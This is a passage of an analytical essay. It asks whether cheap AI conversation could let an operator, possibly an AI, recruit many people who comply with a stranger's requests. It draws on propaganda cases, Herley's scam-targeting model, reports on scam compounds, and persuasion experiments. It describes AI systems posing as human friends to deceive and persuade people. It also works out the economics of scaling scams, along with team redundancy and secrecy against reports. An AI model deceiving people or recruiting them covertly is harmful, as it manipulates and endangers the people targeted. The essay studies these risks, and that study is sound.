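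On this evidence, premise 3 holds about as well for propaganda as it does for fraud. In Rwanda and Germany, a government and armed men backed the messages. In Romania, the messages reached an angry electorate in a close race, and a court annulled the vote. Still, Romania shows that a few percentage points can be all that separates an online campaign from a presidency, which weakens the case for treating the historical record as a bound.

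### Is attention the real limit?

Some sceptics expect little from AI propaganda because most people already read little of what human propagandists write. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites Alex Berenson, an American writer who has published years of articles against COVID vaccines. Most people have read few or none of them. Alexander says that whether people encounter such arguments depends on what the media cover and what they choose to read. In his view, a million AI programs writing like Berenson would not change this, because Berenson alone already writes more than most people will ever look at. Versions tailored to parents, liberals or the elderly might help a little, but human writers already produce those.

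Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make a similar case in their Reuters Institute article. They argue that the main bottleneck is attention, since people have limited time and political messages compete with entertainment as well as with each other. They add that most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and that an AI can improve the quality of a video much more easily than the reputation of whoever posts it. The people who consume the most misinformation go looking for it and can already find plenty, so producing it more cheaply doesn't meet any new demand. Simon and Altay allow an exception for subjects on which little other information circulates.

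The Twitter data fit this well. If the IRA had written ten times as many posts and they had spread the same way, the same 1% of users would still have received 70% of them. The average feed would have held about 40 Russian posts a day, still far fewer than the 106 from news organisations. The radio cases fit too, since RTLM had advantages that online propagandists lack. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans, RTLM was the most popular station, and listeners considered it credible.

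People who already have power often control attention, and Alexander expects propaganda bots to favour them too. Establishment views have many more supporters than fringe ones and far more backing from governments and technology companies. He thinks platforms will find a way to tolerate bots that promote establishment views, and that the larger danger is that bots will entrench official opinion and drown out dissent. China's fabricated posts suggest what this might look like.

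### Conversation is a different product

The attention argument is most convincing for broadcasting. An article takes the same work to write whether ten people read it or ten million, so writers have long been able to produce more than the public can absorb. Each additional conversation, however, takes up more of a human speaker's time. Few people have an expert who will answer their particular objections at any hour, for as long as they like. Automating such conversations could therefore give people something they do not already have in abundance.

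Alexander considers two versions of this possibility. In the milder one, chatbots approach people on social media, pretend to be friendly strangers and patiently answer every doubt about their message. In the worse one, half the people you have known online for months turn out to be bots, which mostly post good material but occasionally claim that a vaccine killed their grandmother. He doubts, for several reasons, that either will happen on a large scale.

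People already screen out strangers. One well-known blogger is approached by many people who want to convince him of something, and he ignores nearly all of them unless he or somebody he trusts knows the person. Platforms could add filters, such as proof of identity or a fee for each account. These are good reasons to expect most cold contact to fail at the first message, but scammers face the same filters and still get plenty of replies.

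He also expects a backlash. If he found out that a friend of one year was a bot built to sell Pepsi, he would never buy another can. That threat should restrain a company or a political party that will still need goodwill next year. It is less likely to deter an operator who hides its identity or needs each person to act only once.

People's limited time also restricts what AI outreach could achieve, through conversation as much as through articles. An AI can hold any number of conversations, but people make only so many friends online, and Alexander expects cryptocurrency scams to take most of the places open to bots. Competition among AI operators for people's time might then matter more than the cost of running any one AI.

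Kalla and Broockman's canvassers provide another reason for doubt. They had voters' undivided attention on the doorstep, but close to an election they still changed almost no votes, so getting someone to listen is only part of the task. Yet those were single, scripted visits about a choice that most people had already made, whereas a friendship kept up over months would give a speaker time to earn trust. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that chatbots have changed opinions in experiments, but notes that the researchers paid people to take part. An operator in the real world would first have to win people's attention.

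Alexander was sceptical, and 95% confident that fewer than 10% of his readers, when asked in 2030, would report having had a good friend for more than a month who was, or probably was, a chatbot. The worry could still stand even if he is right. If 1% of 100 million people formed such a friendship, there would be a million friendships, and a human operator would need a very large staff to maintain them.

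## How much of the limit on human operations is labour?

An AI could keep up a million friendships without hiring anyone. Whether many more people would do what it asks depends on who the extra conversations are with. Human operations choose whom to spend time on, and most of the people they pass over might never have complied.

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley built a simple model of that choice to explain why scammers send emails that almost everyone recognises as scams. His model can also be used to estimate what cheaper labour would be worth.

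### Choosing whom to work

Suppose a scammer can contact N people. A share d of them are viable targets, each of whom would yield a net gain of G if the scammer worked them in full. The others would yield nothing however long he talked to them, so an attempt on one of them loses its cost, C. The first email costs almost nothing to send, so C is mostly the cost of labour for the conversation that follows a reply.

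If a fraction d of people are viable targets, each success brings in G and each failure costs C, then pursuing everyone gains d × G per person on average and loses (1 − d) × C. This is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If 1% of people are viable, for example, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

When pursuing everyone would lose money, the scammer has to be selective. Herley assumes the scammer can rank people, imperfectly, by how promising they look. Near the top of the list, he finds many viable people for each one who wastes his time. The proportion of viable people falls steadily further down. We can plot this as a curve, with the share of all viable people he has pursued so far on the vertical axis and the share of all non-viable people on the horizontal axis. The curve starts steep and flattens as he works down the list.

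The next few names on the list are worth working as long as the expected gain from the viable people among them exceeds the expected loss on the others. The scammer makes the most money by stopping where the two are equal, which is where

*slope of the curve = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)*

When the slope is high, the operation stops near the top of its list. The slope rises when labour gets more expensive, when each success brings in less, or when viable targets become rarer.

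Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" argues that an implausible story saves scammers time. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. A more plausible story would bring more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but it would also attract many people who would use up the scammer's time and then back out. The implausible story deters most of this second group from replying.

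### What cheaper conversation would buy

Herley's main example uses a curve on which a randomly chosen viable person ranks above a randomly chosen non-viable one 90% of the time. Where the curve's slope is 100, the scammer pursues 5.18% of the viable people and 0.029% of the rest. Where the slope is 1, he pursues 81.8% of the viable people and 18.2% of the rest.

Suppose a scammer can contact 100 million people, of whom 10,000 are viable and would each bring in $2,000. If a conversation costs $20, the best stopping point is where the slope is about 100. If AI cuts that cost a hundredfold, the best stopping point moves to where the slope is about 1.

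| | $20 per conversation | 20 cents per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people worked | 518 | 8,180 |
| Non-viable people worked | about 29,000 | about 18.2 million |
| Profit | about $456,000 | about $12.7 million |

The cheaper conversations produce about 16 times as many victims, but also more than 600 times as many fruitless conversations. Making labour free would add only the remaining 1,820 viable people. The scammer can never get beyond 10,000 victims, about 19 times his original total, because cheap labour only helps him reach people who were already viable.

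The fruitless conversations may matter more to an operator that needs secrecy than to a scammer. Herley assumes that online scammers run almost no risk of arrest, so a failed attempt wastes only their labour, but it could also expose a secret operation. If 1 in 10,000 of the people who refused after a full conversation reported it, the scammer with expensive labour would be reported about 3 times and the one with cheap labour about 1,800 times.

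### How high is the ceiling?

The figure of 19 depends on how many viable people the scammer was already missing. Suppose only 1 person in 100,000 were viable, with the same $20 conversations and $2,000 gains. The slope would then be about 1,000, and Herley's scammer would work 0.19% of viable people, or about 2 of the 1,000 in the population. Cutting the cost of a conversation about ninetyfold would lower the slope to 11, and he would work 34% of them, or 340 people. Cheaper labour would therefore multiply his victims by about 180.

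The most that free labour could add is much smaller if the scammer already knows whom to target. On a curve where the ranking is right 99% of the time, he pursues 59.4% of viable people at a slope of 100, so reaching all of them would less than double his total.

Labour therefore limits an operation most when very few people would comply and the operator can't tell who they are. This is truer of the requests in the original worry, such as copying files for a stranger, than of ordinary fraud. So a human operation that got few people to comply may have missed most of those who were willing.

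Herley doubts that scammers can solve the problem by ranking people better. A scammer might need hundreds of past examples to learn what a victim looks like, and can't collect that many if victims are rare. Cheap conversation would weaken this obstacle, because a scammer could afford many failures while collecting the examples. It would also help a scammer survive bad luck. If 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 will all fail, which would cost $20,000 at $20 per attempt but $200 at 20 cents.

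Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, apply Herley's argument to language models. They agree that labour limits human scammers, but they also expect AI to enlarge the pool of victims, since many more people would fall for a subtle and flexible scammer than for a Nigerian prince. Some of those people were already viable victims whom the crude email drove away, so the ceiling already includes them. Others would refuse an ordinary scammer but give in to a more skilful one. If there are many people like that, the ceiling would rise because of better persuasion, not cheaper labour.

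Cheap labour adds some viable targets in one narrow sense. Herley counts a person as viable only if the scammer gains more than the scam costs, so someone with $50 to lose becomes worth scamming once a long conversation costs a few cents. This could hurt a lot of poor people, but the added targets matter less to an operator who wants something other than money.

Herley also proposed planting fake victims to waste scammers' time. In his model, making viable targets ten times rarer can cut the number of victims a thousandfold. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes a version in which AI agents pose as victims and draw scammers into conversation. But this hurts scammers only while conversation takes their time or money. Cheaper AI therefore makes fake victims both cheaper to run and less of a burden, because scammers can use it to handle their side of the conversation.

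### Who does the talking in a scam compound?

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, give the most detailed account of how scam compounds use labour. They studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance online before steering the victim into a fake investment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

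The workers behave much as Herley's model would predict. They drop people who seem to have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, and save their time for the rest. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made the first contact or built up trust. The other 13% handled management, money laundering, technology and the final stage, in which the victim hands over large sums. The researchers pieced this together from insiders' accounts and confirmed the staffing figures with the division's personnel staff. Other divisions may divide the work differently.

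From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI. All 34 interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, chiefly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. There were reports of AI handling first contact on its own, but none of it handling all the trust-building. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models.

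### A week with an AI partner

A cheap AI would replace few workers if it talked badly, so Gressel and colleagues also compared an AI with people. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more than the human partners.

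With 22 volunteers, those percentages are about ten people and four. If the two partners had talked to separate groups, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The comparison is somewhat stronger because the same people met both partners, but the partners also recommended different apps with different pretexts. The human partners worked at a university and had six hours of training, whereas a compound worker may have months of practice and face a beating for missing a quota.

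The request to install a free app was also easy to grant, and people who agree to it might still refuse to send money. Since the volunteers had agreed to chat every day, the trial can't show how many strangers would have answered the AI. But the trial does make it hard to argue that AI conversation is too poor to substitute for human labour in the early stages. Most participants were well educated and used to messaging online, and nearly all of the few who became suspicious of the AI decided it was human.

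### Is AI now cheaper than a trafficked worker?

We can roughly check the insiders' remark about cost, which is more than a year old, against newer figures. *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia's scam centers* (Hansen, 2026) describes a man, Akshit, whose recruiter sold him to a compound in Cambodia for $5,000. He worked 15 hours a day, seven days a week. Workers who brought in $10,000 a month received $800, and those who brought in less got less or nothing.

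If the compound kept such a worker for a year, his pay and purchase price would come to about $1,200 a month, which is about $2.70 an hour or $40 a day. If he kept 20 chats going, each would cost about $2 a day. Food, housing and guards would add to this.

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten commercial models act out a small marketplace scam in 1,200 simulated chats. The same model played both scammer and buyer in each chat, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond, but the computing costs are real. The chats cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents each. Most of those that ended in payment took three or four exchanges, so an exchange cost roughly half a cent. At that rate, 50 exchanges a day with one person would cost about 25 cents.

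The figure for a long romance scam would be higher, because the model has to reread a longer history with each reply. Even so, the insiders' comparison has probably reversed, at least for the conversation itself. Prices were already falling quickly when the insiders spoke. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model beat the original GPT-4 on one task at a hundredth of the price.

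Yet the syndicates that run scam compounds still seek workers. According to PBS's *Criminal gangs increasingly lure victims to work in online scam centers*, the UN migration agency is seeing many more trafficking cases. *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* (Scherling, 2026) reports that trafficked workers work up to 19 hours a day. So far, syndicates seem to be using AI mostly to get more work out of each worker. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigated the compounds' software with the Associated Press, found tools that translate, suggest replies and probably help bosses monitor their workers. Former workers told the Associated Press that AI had cut training and let each of them handle more targets, according to IBTimes UK's *'Everyone Is a Robot There', Criminals Use ChatGPT, Gemini and Starlink*.

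Trafficking may continue for reasons other than AI being unable to do the job alone. Software that doubles what a worker brings in makes each worker more profitable, so a syndicate might buy more of them for some time before replacing any. The syndicates also already have the buildings, guards and recruiters. Another obstacle to replacing workers is that some models refuse to take part. One of the ten that Squire tested refused every conversation, although eight complied in almost all of them.

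Besides requiring wages, human workers create risks for a syndicate because they escape, talk to the police and draw the attention of their own governments. *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes* (Ang, 2025) reports a warning from Ling Li, one of Gressel's co-authors, that automation could leave investigators with fewer informants and foreign governments with less reason to act. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at INTERPOL, expects the trafficking networks to find other uses for people if they are no longer needed for scams.

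### What stays scarce when talk is free

An operator still needs accounts to talk from. Meta told Ang that it had disrupted nearly 8 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres since the start of 2025, and had banned 6.8 million on WhatsApp in the first half of that year. Scammers can clearly get new accounts by the million, but they aren't free. Gressel and colleagues heard of social media and dating profiles, set up with identity documents, that cost $70 to $100. If such a profile lasted for 100 full conversations, it would add 70 cents to $1 to the cost of each, around 50 times what the AI conversation cost in Squire's test.

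With accounts included, the cost of a conversation in the worked example might fall from $20 to $1 instead of 20 cents. The best stopping point on Herley's curve would be at a slope of 5, where the scammer pursues about half of the viable people. He would have ten times as many victims as before, instead of sixteen. If platforms often closed accounts that were still sending first messages, the cost of accounts would also limit how many people he could approach.

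Turning a response into money also takes work. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, estimated the profit from targeted emails that try to get people to click a link. An expert needed half an hour to prepare each email, while their AI system needed a minute of human time and about 4 cents of computing. People clicked equally often on both kinds. For a scammer whose time is worth the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, their middle estimate of profit was $1.20 an hour using the expert's emails and $98 an hour using the AI system's.

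The $98 estimate leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and it assumes that the same share of clicks pay as in legitimate marketing. If each click needed ten minutes of a person's attention, the $98 would fall to about $13. AI would still be far ahead, but the scammer would spend most of the working day following up clicks.

Something similar could happen in the compounds. Every insider Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that senior specialists take over for the final stage, and the researchers expect this to remain human work because a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. The 13% of staff outside the early stages come to about 39 people in the division of 300. If AI replaced everyone else and the syndicate wanted ten times as many victims, it would need about 390 of these staff at the same productivity, more than the whole division employed before. Other compounds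 may not always reserve the final stage for specialists, since Akshit, a low-level worker, told Hansen that he moved between all the roles, including the last. The compounds are also adding human work that text can't replace. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) describes advertisements for people to make around a hundred live video calls a day.

The money then has to reach the scammer without a bank or the police stopping it. Herley notes that criminals can steal millions of passwords, but have to recruit and manage people, called mules, to empty the accounts. Many mules don't know they are part of a crime. According to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, criminals commonly recruit them through fake job offers and romance scams. Like the victims who pay, these mules are doing what a stranger asked, so scammers could find them more easily if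 conversation took less labour.

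## Does tailoring make more people comply?

Cheaper conversation mostly helps an operator find people who would have complied anyway. Defenders of the worry expect tailoring to do more than that, by winning over people whom an ordinary stranger would fail to persuade. But they use the word for three different things:

- using personal data that the operator held before the conversation, such as someone's age, job or politics
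- responding to what the person says during the conversation
- learning from a very large number of conversations which approach works on which people

Human con artists have always looked people up and listened to their answers. None of them has had millions of conversations to learn from.

### What personal data adds

The largest test so far found that personal data makes AI slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a chosen position. The researchers measured how far participants' agreement shifted on a 0–100 scale, compared with a control group.

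In some conversations, the AI received personal data about the participant. In the simplest version, this was the participant's starting opinion and their reasons, in their own words. Other versions trained the AI on conversations that also included details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. On average, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version added more than one point. Telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive, added 2.29 points. The shifts produced by two releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in the final stages.

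A smaller study seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's side were 81% higher with GPT-4 when it had this information than with a human who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than that same human baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. Having the information did not detectably help human opponents.

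The headline figure of 81% therefore compares an AI that had personal data with humans who had none. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates what the data added. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. They now estimate that the data raised the odds by 49%, with an interval from 3% lower to 128% higher. That is compatible with a large benefit or none, so the study no longer conflicts with the small effect in the 707-issue experiments.

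Other results are mixed. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages written by ChatGPT had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile, across studies with 1,788 participants in total. Hackenburg and Margetts, however, found no benefit from tailoring messages to demographics. Teeny and Matz have argued that demographic tailoring fails when people don't care much about those traits, and that tailoring to personality or moral values would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their earlier result might be a lower bound on what AI could do.

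Tailoring can also backfire. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to decide whether a fictional city should set money aside for the risks of a flood barrier. Experts recommended doing so, and an AI then argued against them. The AI was less persuasive when it explained its points through the participant's job, studies or hobbies than when it used plain language. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget changed their minds, and tailoring had no detectable effect on how many did. The tailoring was clumsy, since the AI announced that it was drawing on the person's background and kept its underlying arguments the same.

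In another set of experiments, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. An operator working from old or mistaken data might therefore do better with generic appeals.

Yazan and colleagues also describe political experiments by Lin and colleagues that show how easily researchers can overestimate the effect of tailoring. In the first three experiments, every participant received personalised answers, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. The fourth experiment included a group without personalised answers, and the groups did not differ significantly.

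The effects may be small partly because an AI can learn someone's opinions by talking to them, which makes advance data redundant. If so, data should help most before the conversation starts, when an operator making cold contact still needs a reply. A scammer who knows which bank someone uses can pose as that bank, and a recruiter who knows who is out of work can offer them a job. These experiments can't test whether data helps at that stage because the participants had already agreed to take part. Data could also help an operator decide whom to contact, which would improve the ranking in Herley's model without making the AI more persuasive.

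### Responding to what people say

Conversation persuades better than a fixed message. In two of the 707-issue experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word argument written by an AI instead of talking to one. Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.9 points (41%) more than reading its message, and talking to GPT-4.5 shifted them by 3.6 points (52%) more.

Some of that gain may have come from the AI making more arguments, not from fitting them to the person. The conversations averaged seven exchanges, which leaves room for many more claims than 200 words do. The researchers also tried telling the AI to draw out people's views before making its case, a technique known as deep canvassing, but this worked significantly worse than simply telling it to be persuasive.

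Comparisons with skilled humans, who can also listen and respond, support this explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for persuading people. AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

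To try to close the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After about eight hours with the tool, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. They had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had averaged 294 words with almost no delay. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the difference between it and the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from -1.7 to 1.6.

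The slowed AI could still respond to everything people wrote, but it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from giving people more information rather than from understanding each person better.

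An AI that poses as a human in a scam or covert propaganda campaign can't send 300 words in a second without arousing suspicion, so it would have to give up most of this advantage or drop the disguise. It might lose little by dropping the disguise, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. Slowing down might also be acceptable, because at human speed the AI still matched coached champions, whom few scam compounds can hire. In the week-long trial of AI and human chat partners described earlier, the AI did well while passing as human.

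But the experiments' rules may have favoured the AI. Every conversation took place in text, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply. Scam workers can do both, and many already have ChatGPT to help them.

A fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts, which increased the value of each complier. The share who complied by giving anything at all was only 6.0 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

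### How long the effect lasts

In the 707-issue experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. Less remains after longer periods. In September 2026, the team that had tested AI against debaters and canvassers surveyed its participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

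People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it the recipients gave away.

How much this fading matters depends on the request. If an operator needs someone to copy a file once, the effect only has to last until that is done. An operator who wants a helper for a year would have to keep persuading them. AI conversations cost little enough to make that possible, but the experiments do not show whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or people would tire of them.

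*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) offers a hint. In the study, 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. The AI drew on a long questionnaire about their lives for some participants, used summaries of their earlier conversations for others, and had no information about a third group. Repeated contact changed people's sense of closeness to the AI, and their views of its usefulness and competence, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did make some difference to how they sought advice and shared information.

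The AI in that study gave advice rather than pursuing an aim of its own. If the result carries over to persuasion, how many times an AI talks to someone may matter more than what it knows about them. That would make the labour reply more important and the tailoring reply less so.

### Learning from millions of conversations

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that an AI could learn from far more conversations than any human. He illustrates this with a hypothetical tool and made-up numbers. The tool has learned that most people in a particular demographic get flustered when it challenges them on a philosophical argument. If it then expresses sympathy and changes the subject, half of them will accept a related argument a week later, compared with 10% otherwise.

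He adds that people have partly protected themselves from propaganda by learning to recognise it. Past propagandists had only slow and unreliable evidence of what worked. A tool that talked to the whole population could learn continuously, so it might adapt faster than people's defences.

There is some evidence that AI can learn from past conversations how to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second AI that predicted how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the persuading AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model rated highest. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of models with openly available weights. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points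 to the effect of commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively.

The researchers think a better version would do more, since theirs could choose only among replies written under the same instructions. They also used their data to pick the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, training and personal data, which shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. But they found no significant improvement when they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations.

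These results mostly show that an AI can learn what works on people in general, whereas Kokotajlo's claim is about learning which approaches work on which people. The closest test of his claim is a version of the reward model that also learned from each participant's opinions, demographics and politics, and there too the personal data added less than a point. Tens of thousands of conversations may be too few to reveal the patterns he has in mind, or there may be few such patterns to find. Tailoring can only help if different people respond differently to the same argument, and Salvi and colleagues note that earlier researchers have disputed whether they do.

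An AI might also practise persuasion without people. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model became more persuasive by training against another language model that played the listener, though it was still less persuasive than the leading models. The listeners in the tests were also language models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to humans.

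The kind of compliance that people worry about is the hardest to learn from. Every conversation in the 707-issue experiments produced a measurement, because each person's opinion either moved or didn't. If only 1 person in 100,000 complies, 56,283 conversations produce about half a complier on average. If an operator needed 300 compliers to tell which approach worked on whom, it would have to hold 30 million conversations. The computing would cost $450,000 at 1.5 cents per conversation, the price of the short scam chats that Squire simulated. Accounts at 70 cents to $1 per conversation would add $21 million to $30 million. A state or a large syndicate could afford that, but people would have 30 million opportunities to report the operation.

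### From opinions to actions

An operator could save most of that money by practising on people's opinions, which is easier, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the same methods would get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as animal welfare and electoral reform. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

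The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures. In both experiments, the correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures was close to zero. But one experiment compared only 15 versions and the other only 8, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

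The petition result also suggests that most of the experiments on tailoring may be weak evidence about whether it gets people to act, because they measured opinions. In the second experiment, the best strategy let the AI choose among all the techniques during the conversation. It raised signing by 23.7 points, a little more than the best single technique. An AI that adapts its method to the person may therefore have a modest advantage, although the gain may have come from combining several techniques.

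The actions in these experiments required little of participants, and there is weak evidence that AI does less well when an action takes more effort. In the first experiment, participants could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. Talking to the AI led them to make only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. Even this task was tedious but harmless, whereas copying an employer's files for a stranger could get someone fired.

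### Who has to move?

An average can also hide what happens to the few people most likely to comply, who matter most to the worry about AI outreach. Suppose that willingness to do what a stranger asks follows a bell curve, and that only the most willing 1 in 100,000 people comply. The threshold for complying is then about 4.26 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely people differ) above the average. In the second petition experiment, the AI raised support by 0.15 standard deviations. The table shows the effect of raising willingness by that amount, and by a much smaller amount, in a population of 100 million.

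| Who becomes more willing | Average shift (standard deviations) | Compliers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1,000 |
| Everybody, by 0.15 | 0.15 | about 1,900 |
| 15% of people, all from the less willing half, by 1 | 0.15 | 1,000 |
| Only the most willing 55,000, by 1 | 0.0005 | about 55,000 |

An average shift of 0.15 toward complying nearly doubles the number of compliers if everyone shifts, but adds none if only reluctant people do. If the AI affects only people who were already close to complying, the number of compliers can rise 55-fold while the average barely changes. An experiment that measured the average would then find no effect.

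The bell curve is an assumption. If very willing people are more common than it implies, a small rise in everyone's willingness would increase the number of compliers by a smaller factor. But the difference between moving reluctant people and moving nearly willing ones does not depend on the curve's exact shape.

In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among those who had. If requests for riskier favours work the same way, AI would have most effect on people already inclined to help, which is the worrying case. But many people support animal welfare, and signing a petition lets them act on that view. There may be no similar group willing to break the law at a stranger's request. Where such groups do exist, among people with a grievance against their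 employer or government, an operator might gain more from finding them than from improving its arguments.

The participants in these experiments had also signed up to have a conversation for pay. People who would never join such a study may be harder to persuade, or they may be lonelier and therefore easier to persuade.

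## Does a single agenda turn scattered compliers into power?

An operator who found a thousand people willing to take risks for a stranger would still have to put them to use. Defenders of the worry reply that an AI could do this far better than the fraud industry does. Fraud victims are split among rival gangs, and each additional victim adds one more payment. A thousand people helping one planner could divide a task and achieve something that none of them could do alone. Defenders are therefore claiming, about the fourth factor, that each complier adds more when the planner already has more of them.

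A single agenda makes only some groups of compliers more powerful. Compliers are more useful together when their skills or access complement each other. For example, someone who can read a company's accounts is more useful to a planner who also knows someone able to obtain them. Coordinated timing can also help. A thousand people can block an office's phone lines by calling on the same morning, but their calls would only be a nuisance if spread over a year.

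Compliers who duplicate each other add much less. A planner with 500 couriers and nothing for them to carry gains little from one more. Another complier can also leave the planner worse off, because unreliable people waste the work of everyone who depended on them, and a helper who is easy to trace may lead the police to the rest.

### A task with ten roles

Suppose a plan needs ten different roles, such as a translator, an accountant and somebody with a key to a certain kind of building. If a share p of compliers can fill any given role, and the planner has n compliers, the chance of filling all ten is

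*(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)¹⁰*

The inner part is the chance that at least one complier fits a given role. The formula assumes the roles are independent and equally rare.

| Share of compliers who fit each role | 1,000 compliers | 10,000 compliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | almost zero | 1% |

In the middle row, having ten times as many compliers raises the search's chance of success from almost zero to almost certain. A scammer with ten times as many victims would make only ten times as much money. Cheap conversation could therefore be worth more to a planner than to a scammer.

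A planner's chance of assembling a full team depends mostly on the rarest role. If nine roles each suit 1 complier in 100 and the tenth suits 1 in 10,000, a planner with 1,000 compliers has less than a 10% chance of filling all ten. Only a few people in the whole population can fill some roles. If only 20 people hold a certain key and 1 person in 100,000 complies, contacting more people will not help once all 20 have been contacted.

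The ten people must then do their jobs. If each does so 90% of the time, all ten do so only 35% of the time. The planner could recruit spares, but every spare is another person who might go to the police. Suppose 90% of helpers do their job, 8% quietly drop out and 2% report the plan, and a single report ends it. A second helper per role raises the plan's chance of success from 35% to 62%, but with a third it falls to 54%, because there is a 45% chance that at least one of 30 people will report it.

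If helpers didn't know about each other or the aim, a report from one of them would do less damage. But people who don't know the aim cannot easily improvise when something goes wrong.

### Saboteurs recruited over Telegram

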